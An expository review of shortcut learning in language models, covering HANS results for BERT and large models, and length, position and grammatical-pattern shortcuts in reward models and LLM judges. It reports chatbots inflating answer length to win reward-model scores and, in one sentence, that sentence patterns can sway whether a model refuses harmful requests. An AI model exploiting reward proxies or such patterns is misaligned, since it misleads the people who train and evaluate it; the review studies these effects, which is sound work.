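The 261 examples that contradict the overlap heuristic may do little to discourage a model from using it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 examples that contradict the overlap heuristic, against 2,158 that support it. One of the 128 has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which a model can hardly get right without attending to word order.

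McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have the same gap, since it did not seem specific to one MultiNLI genre. Workers asked to write a false or merely possible hypothesis rarely think of rearranging the premise.

Only about 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples fit even the broadest heuristic exactly, so models seem unlikely to learn the rule from these alone. Pairs that share most of their words, which the counts leave out, probably also encourage models to predict entailment from overlap. A model that has learned to treat more overlap as stronger evidence of entailment could also make the opposite error of rejecting true hypotheses that share few words with the premise.

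### The HANS challenge set

The challenge set is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which Stacey and colleagues later used in their test of human highlights. McCoy and colleagues generated it from sentence templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

$$\text{The } N_1 \; P \text{ the } N_2 \; V. \;\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2 \; V.$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are nouns, $P$ is a preposition and $V$ is a verb. Filling it in gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

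Each heuristic has ten subcases, or kinds of example. The heuristic gives the correct answer in five of them and the wrong answer in the other five. HANS has 1,000 examples for each of the 30 subcases, or 30,000 in total, and half are entailed. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. If a model trained on three labels predicts "neutral" or "contradiction", the prediction counts as non-entailment.

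Several controls make the results easier to interpret:

- The examples for one heuristic never fit a narrower one. No hypothesis in the overlap set is a subsequence of its premise, for example.
- Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it. HANS has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could get right just by noticing that books don't read.
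- Where an example depends on the ways a verb can be used, the verb occurs at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each of them.

McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three other models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, using a form of LSTM, and SPINN builds its representation of a sentence by following a parse tree. The researchers expected each type of input to favour a different heuristic, such as overlap for a model that ignores order and constituents for one that works with trees.

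The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the three HANS figures in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models predicted entailment for nearly every example in HANS. Their overall accuracy is therefore about 50%, the same as guessing, so a single HANS score can hide the pattern, while separate accuracy on the non-entailed half reveals it.

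Every model failed on all three sets, so the expected match between models and heuristics did not appear. This makes sense because the heuristics are nested, and a model that relies on overlap alone will fail on all three sets. DA must be treating the sets alike, since it does not use word order. SPINN did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent sets, so the parse trees may have helped a little.

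BERT's few correct answers on non-entailed pairs came from particular subcases. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It was never right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

People find HANS harder than ordinary NLI data. The 95 crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, so their errors do not come from treating shared words as proof of entailment.

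### Missing grammar or a shortcut?

HANS also tests grammar. A model that had never learned what a passive is, or which noun a verb goes with, would fail many of its examples, and a preference for shared words would not be the cause. Telling a model to stop relying on shared words therefore only helps if it has something better to rely on.

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was almost always right on examples with that label and almost always wrong on the others. Ignorance of grammar alone does not explain this, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time on both labels. But a model that didn't know grammar might rely on word overlap because it had nothing else to use, so BERT could both lack grammar and use the overlap shortcut.

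There is some evidence that BERT already had the relevant grammatical knowledge. McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg's earlier finding that the same pretrained BERT is good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think it unlikely that training on MultiNLI, which contains far less text than BERT's pretraining data, erased this ability. In their view, MultiNLI did not require BERT to use it for inference.

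They tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training set, about 8% of its size. The new examples used the same 30 templates as HANS, but none appeared in HANS itself. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM also reached at least 99% on every part. DA still scored only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, as expected, because it does not represent word order. The objection is therefore correct for DA, and no feedback about overlap could have fixed the model.

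A perfect score on familiar templates could just mean that BERT had memorised them. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six subcases out of the added data and testing BERT on them. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Example | Correct label | Trained on MultiNLI only | With added data, but none from this subcase |
|---|---|---|---|
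| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | Not entailed | 1 | 93 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | Not entailed | 6 | 39 |
| The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | Not entailed | 0 | 7 |
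| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | Not entailed | 39 | 8 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailed | 100 | 3 |

The first row is the best evidence that BERT had been relying on a shortcut. BERT went from never recognising a swap of subject and object to always recognising it, even though the added data contained no such swaps.

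Accuracy fell in the last two rows. The added data contained many passive premises labeled "non-entailment", and BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, treating a passive premise as never entailing anything. This case was deliberately difficult, because the data included close look-alikes with the opposite label, but accuracy fell on other subcases too. Average accuracy on the withheld examples rose from 12% to 56% over the 15 non-entailed subcases and fell from 98% to 73% over the 15 entailed ones. Overall, accuracy on constructions missing from the added data rose from 55% to 64%, a much smaller improvement than the first rows suggest.

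The extra training also helped on a separate set of comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which a sentence like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" is paired with a version that swaps the two animals. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

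So the objection holds for only some constructions. BERT clearly could distinguish subjects from objects but was not doing so. For "The senators paid in the office danced", where "paid" first looks like the main verb, these experiments do not show that BERT had the grammatical knowledge needed. People also misread such sentences.

### One hundred runs of the same training

The figures for BERT above come from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained network and used the same data. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training examples.

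| Test examples | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – of which subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – of which passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On the ordinary examples in the development set, pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on examples that swapped the subject and object, one run got none right and another got two thirds right.

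All the runs started with the same pretrained knowledge of grammar, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why their results differed. Whether BERT applied that knowledge depended partly on chance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one training reaches. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

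Later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models supports the idea of separate solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the models that did well on the overlap examples and those that failed lie in different basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low training loss, separated from other basins by settings that fit the data worse. If this is right, a weak correction may leave a model in the basin where it started, though nobody has tested this for word-level feedback.

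None of the 100 runs got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right, or more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence examples. Retraining with a new random seed therefore does not fix these failures.

The variation also makes it easy to overestimate how well a repair works. Someone who trains BERT once, applies feedback and trains it again could see accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples rise by 30 points through luck alone. Using 25 seeds is therefore a strength of Stacey and colleagues' study. The variation was still large in 2026, when Ravuru and Srivastava reported 9.5% accuracy for ordinary BERT on the same examples, plus or minus 9.8 points.

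### Large language models on the same examples

Most of these results concern models from 2018 to 2020. Today, people usually give a large language model the two sentences in a prompt and ask whether one follows from the other, without training it specifically on MultiNLI.

The most recent score for a large commercial model on all of HANS appears to be in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). GPT-4o answered 82% of the pairs correctly, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, they retrained BERT on MultiNLI ten times. It averaged 52% and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs. An earlier study they cite found 75% for ChatGPT-3.5.

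GPT-4o still sometimes accepted non-entailed pairs. When Min and colleagues gave it a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its accuracy on HANS rose to 87%. They attribute the rise to the model answering "no" more readily, because the diagrams exaggerate small differences between sentences. On MultiNLI, adding the diagrams lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%. On HANS, it produced 1,759 more "no" answers and roughly 1,500 more correct answers, so most of the new "no" answers must have been right. With the text alone, GPT-4o had therefore wrongly accepted at least about a tenth of the non-entailed pairs.

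*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks down results by heuristic for somewhat older models, using 3,000 HANS examples per heuristic and several prompting methods. The three worked examples in the prompt came from MultiNLI. The table shows percentage accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Model and prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
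| GPT-4, no worked examples | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, three worked examples | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no worked examples | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5, three worked examples | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no worked examples | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three worked examples | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with rearranged words but misjudged about a quarter of the subsequence pairs. The other two models were much weaker, and worked examples made them worse. With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "entailment" almost every time, as the 2019 models had. Also asking it to reason step by step brought its accuracy back up to between 38% and 66%.

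Reasoning did not always prevent a model from using these shortcuts. Gemini-Pro was given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked whether the professor recommended the bankers. Its written analysis described the two sentences as syntactically identical and concluded that the second must be true.

Worked examples had the opposite effect in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. These models did poorly on HANS with no worked examples and much better with even one. The source of the examples may explain the disagreement. *Lost in Inference* took its examples from the benchmark being tested, and HANS examples show that shared words are not enough to establish entailment, which three random MultiNLI examples almost certainly do not show. The models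 also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about model size. Yuan and colleagues concluded, based mainly on the LLaMA2 series, that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size in both of their model families. They also searched the training data of two Llama-style models of their own for passages from HANS and found almost none, so memorisation of test examples is unlikely to explain the better scores.

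Small and lightly trained models still score close to chance:

- *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on just 32 SNLI examples. Their HANS scores ranged from 49.9% to 57.1%. Several had barely learned the task, so their scores reveal little about shortcuts, but the best of them, OPT-13B, reached 82.9% on SNLI and still only 57.1% on HANS.
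- In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, scored 52.3%. Amplifying the attention heads that help it link a word such as "who" to its place in a clause raised this to 54.9%. That is a small gain, but it fits the view that weak grammar is part of the problem in small models.
- *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. The method it proposes improved their HANS accuracy mainly on non-entailed pairs, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left errors of the familiar kind.

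There seem to be no published HANS scores for the leading commercial models of 2026. Shortcut researchers still tend to use HANS with BERT, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) does, because a model that reliably has the fault is more useful for testing repairs. The newest models are unlikely to do worse than GPT-4o, but how much of the remaining 18% they have eliminated is unknown.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (late 2025) tested models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, comparing versions that describe likely events with versions that have the same grammar but describe unlikely ones. A model that worked out the grammar would do equally well on both. The median gap in favour of the likely events was 26.8 percentage points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. These figures are not a substitute for HANS scores, because the cue is plausibility rather than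 overlap. They still give some reason for caution, since they show recent models relying on plausibility instead of grammar when the sentences are hard enough.

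## Length, position and grammatical patterns as shortcuts

HANS tests how two sentences relate. A single text can also contain cues that are not in any single word, such as its length, its grammatical pattern, or the position of the answer. A model relies on a whole-text shortcut when it uses one of these cues instead of the reason for the label.

### Cues that no word carries

For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, each cue is a function $c(x)$ of the whole text.

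| Cue | Value of $c(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Length | $L$, the number of words |
| Position | the number of the sentence that contains the answer, or the answer's place in a list |
| Grammatical pattern | 1 if the words' part-of-speech tags contain a given sequence, otherwise 0 |

A part-of-speech tag is the grammatical category of a word, such as noun, verb or adverb.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length as the number of characters in an answer, and uses similar counts for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that make text bold. Word-level feedback could express the exclamation mark shortcut as "ignore exclamation marks" because the mark is a single symbol, but length has no symbol of its own.

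Suppose someone asks whether a museum is open and gets one of these answers:

- No, it is closed.
- No, it is closed, as far as I know.
- No, it is closed, which many visitors find annoying.

The second and third answers both have nine words, but different words make them longer. Telling a model to ignore "as far as I know" has no effect on the third answer. A list that covered all possible padding would have to include the whole vocabulary.

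Position can change while every word stays the same, as when "sadly" moved to the end of its sentence. Moving a whole sentence within a passage likewise changes where an answer appears.

Grammatical patterns can stay the same while all the words change. "The old dog slept" and "A small car stopped" have no words in common, but both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a verb.

Marks on particular words therefore miss any text that has the cue in other words.

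### Length in preference data

The length shortcut matters most in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred answer, and train the reward model to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x, y)$. The scores should predict the labels through

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{R(x,\,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,\,y_1)} + e^{R(x,\,y_2)}}$$

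The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the scores depend on length, the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this on three datasets. The correlations in the table are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

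| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgments | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | A language model told to write a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores follow length closely. Singhal and colleagues studied how the models learned to find out why. On most pairs, a model never became confident about which answer was better. Its confident correct predictions were mostly on pairs where the longer answer was labelled better, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one was. Length seems to have been one of the few features of the data that were easy to learn.

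The chatbots then learned to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Chatbots trained this way won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the original model on the three datasets. Those trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

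The judges were language models, which may themselves have favoured long answers. But that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained chatbots. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the chatbots' answers got longer by becoming more descriptive. A reward that measures only length can apparently make answers better, so length may not be purely a shortcut.

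### Newer measurements of length

Length alone is a poor predictor of human preference in some recent data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested three simple rules, including picking the longer reply, and found that they were right between 51.8% and 52.9% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest effect of length, too weak to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

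Reward models still depend somewhat on answer length. *PIKA* (2025), which produced training data for chatbots, used a reward model to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between score and length was 0.31. This correlation is well below the values from 2023, although the data and the method of calculation differ.

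A reward model can also depend strongly on length even when length has little effect on its overall accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used pairs of short scenarios from an ethics test to estimate how each extra token changed the odds that a reward model would choose a scenario. Its coefficients of 0.07 to 0.14 per token imply that ten extra tokens would multiply the odds by about two to four. But the better and worse scenarios had nearly the same average length, so correcting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03, and accuracy on this test alone would have given no reason to suspect length.

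These figures don't rule out the possibility that longer answers really are better. The same is true of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which language models ranked medical answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, and of 3 places in six-turn conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote each one, but a model's longer answers may still contain more of what the patient needs.

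Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using school mathematics, where a person can check whether an answer is correct. They generated three answers to each question:

- a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words
- a wrong answer, averaging 184 words
- a verbose version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words

A reward model that judges correctness should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five reward models in the study failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise answers and chose the verbose ones at a high rate. Both versions were correct, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models did worse with the verbose answers, so making a correct answer longer could lead them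 to prefer a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave longer answers higher scores on a broad benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. A positive correlation alone doesn't show whether a model rewards length too much or too little, because that depends on how much longer good answers should be.

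*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) ran a similar test on models that take both images and text, varying the length of the answer options. On a set of bird photographs, GPT-4o chose correctly 89.5% of the time when all options were equally long and 80.3% when the correct one was shorter than the others. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 50.7%. Option length has nothing to do with which bird is in the picture, so relying on it is a shortcut.

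Word-level feedback helps little in these cases because the extra words in a verbose solution are mostly ordinary words that other solutions need.

### Answers in the first sentence

Researchers first paid attention to position as a shortcut in reading comprehension. In *extractive question answering*, a model receives a question and a passage and marks where the answer starts and ends. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. The answer is in the first sentence of the passage in 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training examples.

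They trained BERT on those examples alone and tested it on passages where the answer could appear anywhere. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Training data | F1 on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the same size | 85.06 |
| Only answers in the first sentence | 37.48 |
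| The same examples, with passages cut to the first sentence | 81.18 |
| The same examples, with the sentences shuffled | 81.90 |

BERT trained on examples with the answer in the first sentence scored 85.81 when the answer was in that position and 12.12 when it was elsewhere. It had learned to rely more on the answer's position than on its content. BiDAF and XLNet had the same problem. XLNet represents positions relative to one another, which helped a little, but its score still fell to 45.27.

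The last row is the best evidence that the cue is not in the words themselves, because shuffling the sentences restored most of the lost performance without changing any words in the training data.

A person looking at highlights from the biased model would probably notice that they always fall at the top of the passage, which makes a position shortcut easier to spot than a length shortcut. But the highlighted words differ from passage to passage. When the right answer is in the first sentence, they include it, so training the model to ignore them would train it to ignore correct evidence.

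The experiment used an extreme dataset. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on all of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence, it scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest. So BERT readily learns the shortcut when no training example contradicts it, but a moderate imbalance did no visible harm.

### The order of two answers

Developers now often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and the verdict can depend on which answer the prompt presents first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a *position flip* as a case where swapping the order of the two answers changes which one the judge prefers.

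LLM judges often change which answer they prefer when the order of the two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared answers that contained advertising. Their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable model.

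*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested longer texts. The table shows how often some of its judges contradicted themselves by choosing the same position after the two texts were swapped.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical research reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
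| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

The two creative texts in each pair were about equally long, so length cannot explain these results.

Some flips may just be noise. Imagine a judge that ignores the texts and picks the first place with probability $p$. The chance that it picks the same place in both orders is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For a judge that decides by coin toss, $p$ is 0.5 and the result is 50%. GPT-5.2's 55.6% on the medical reviews is close to that, so it could reflect near-random verdicts with no preference for either position. GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% does look like a response to position, because a judge that ignored the texts would have to pick its favoured position about 88% of the time to reach that figure.

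*Judging the Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction between *position bias*, a consistent tendency to favour one position, and *position sensitivity*, verdicts that reverse when the order changes. On its controlled pairs, position bias was negligible (no more than 0.04), but models still differed in how often their verdicts reversed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties changed 16% to 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions, depending on how long the model could reason, but the first party won 44% to 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

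Other judges strongly favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three of them on summaries of news articles. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured it less strongly, by 68 to 38.

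Yet GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where that answer won on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the disagreement suggests that even a single model has no fixed position preference. Telling GPT-4o-mini to "stop favouring the second answer" might fix the bias for news summaries and worsen it elsewhere, so "the order should not matter" would be a better correction.

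Position seems to matter most when the answers are hard to tell apart on content. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is greatest when the two answers are close in quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* found that judges agreed with the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they did not flip, but on only 47% to 51% where they did.

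Questions with one clearly correct answer fit the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but about as many answers became correct as became wrong, so the models were probably guessing instead of favouring a letter.

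Swapping the order does not rule out every position effect, because a prompt contains other lists. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options in a judge's instructions affects the scores, even when the judge sees only one answer. Reward models can also be sensitive to position. In the study by Fein and colleagues, moving the correct option in multiple-choice questions changed results by 2% to 28%, and the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option.

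### Sentence patterns that go with a topic

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that occurs frequently in a body of text. Some templates are much more common in one kind of text than another, so a model could learn to recognise a topic from the grammar and answer accordingly. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether language models do this.

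They treat a template $\tau$ as spuriously predictive in a domain $d$, meaning a subject area, when

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

In words, the template is significantly more frequent in that domain than in the data as a whole. Pointwise mutual information makes the same comparison for words and labels.

Their best-known example starts from the question "Where is Paris located?", whose pattern Adam Zewe of MIT News describes as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that has seen many questions about countries with this pattern may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same pattern.

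To test whether this happens systematically, the researchers built a dataset whose grammar they controlled. They took facts from TRex, a collection based on Wikipedia, in four domains: locations, people, organisations and creative works. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Paris to France, and the model has to supply the object. Each type of fact had its own sentence template. The one for countries gives sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

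The wording is deliberately vague. The words "is located in" would reveal that the topic is geography, whereas "association" could apply to anything. Shaib and colleagues wrote two versions of each template by hand, had Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and checked the results. The training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects.

They then tested the models with five kinds of prompt, illustrated here with the Paris question.

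| Prompt | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

Each kind of prompt came in two forms. The in-domain form used the template paired with the fact in training. The cross-domain form used a template from another domain, so a fact about a country might appear in the pattern for musical or literary genres: "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with France." The templates are equally vague, so the correct answer is still France. A model that has learned the fact and interprets the sentence should do equally well on both forms.

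The models were OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first in-domain and then cross-domain.

| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
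| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Changing the template roughly halved accuracy on exact prompts, and the largest model lost the most. The versions without instruction training showed the same pattern.

The paraphrase results suggest that unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the two larger models' errors. Paraphrases also depart from the training template, but the 13B model still answered 84% of the in-domain paraphrases correctly, compared with 40% of exact prompts in another domain's template. The borrowed template therefore lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar wording did. For the smallest model, the corresponding figures are closer, at 53% and 42%, so unfamiliarity might explain most of its drop.

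Reversing the meaning of a prompt with antonyms hardly affected accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on meaning. It is less certain whether they depended on the tags. An antonym prompt such as "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps many of the original words, while a disfluent prompt such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" can replace everything except the name. If the template alone triggered the answer, the disfluent prompts should have worked nearly as well, but they produced correct answers at most 24% of the time in-domain. The models may have responded to a combination of the pattern and certain familiar words.

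Replacing words with synonyms left accuracy almost unchanged, so no short list of words that a person could mark as feedback seems likely to cover the cue.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. The table gives the results for synonym prompts, again with in-domain accuracy first.

| Model | Sentiment of tweets | NLI |
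|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

These drops are weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment. The researchers did not know which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered the exact prompt correctly, and as cross-domain if it did not. Replacing a word with a synonym will probably not change whether the model answers correctly, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap between the two groups, whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

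They also found that grammatical patterns can influence whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### When form is a legitimate reason

The form of a text is sometimes part of the reason for its label, so length, position and grammar are not always shortcuts. For example, a model that looks for questions in a transcript should use word order.

One way to tell whether a text's length, position or grammatical pattern is a shortcut is to change it and keep everything else that matters to the task. If the model's answer changes but the correct label doesn't, the model is using a shortcut. If the correct label changes too, the feature was a valid reason for the answer.

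The order of two answers in a judge's prompt is the easiest case. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the order, and it doesn't affect which answer is better. Swapping the answers changes only their order, so any verdict that depends on the order is faulty.

The position of a sentence within a passage is less clearly a shortcut, because the passage's author chose it. News articles usually put the main point first, so a model that summarises news can reasonably rely on position. Ko and colleagues argued that a question-answering model should not learn position, since later passages may not follow the same distribution. This is a reason to distrust the cue even where it works, but the argument is more convincing for finding a fact, which could be anywhere, than for finding the main point.

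Grammar is harder to separate out, because a model can only get many of the pairs in HANS right by using it. Telling a model to disregard grammar would therefore be a mistake. Shaib told Zewe that news has its own writing style and that models learn this structure along with the meaning. Recognising a news report by its style is fine if the task is to identify news reports. The fault in the synthetic experiment was that the answer to a factual question changed with the style. Shaib and colleagues also concede that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely, which is why they used part-of-speech templates that can carry many meanings.

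Length is the most difficult of the three, because lengthening a text means adding something to it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that length "may be a legitimate feature", since longer answers can be more informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of an answer into its desirability and its "information mass", and tests information mass with some prompts that ask for padding and others that ask for relevant detail. On this view, length is a proxy for information, and it is misleading when the extra words contain none.

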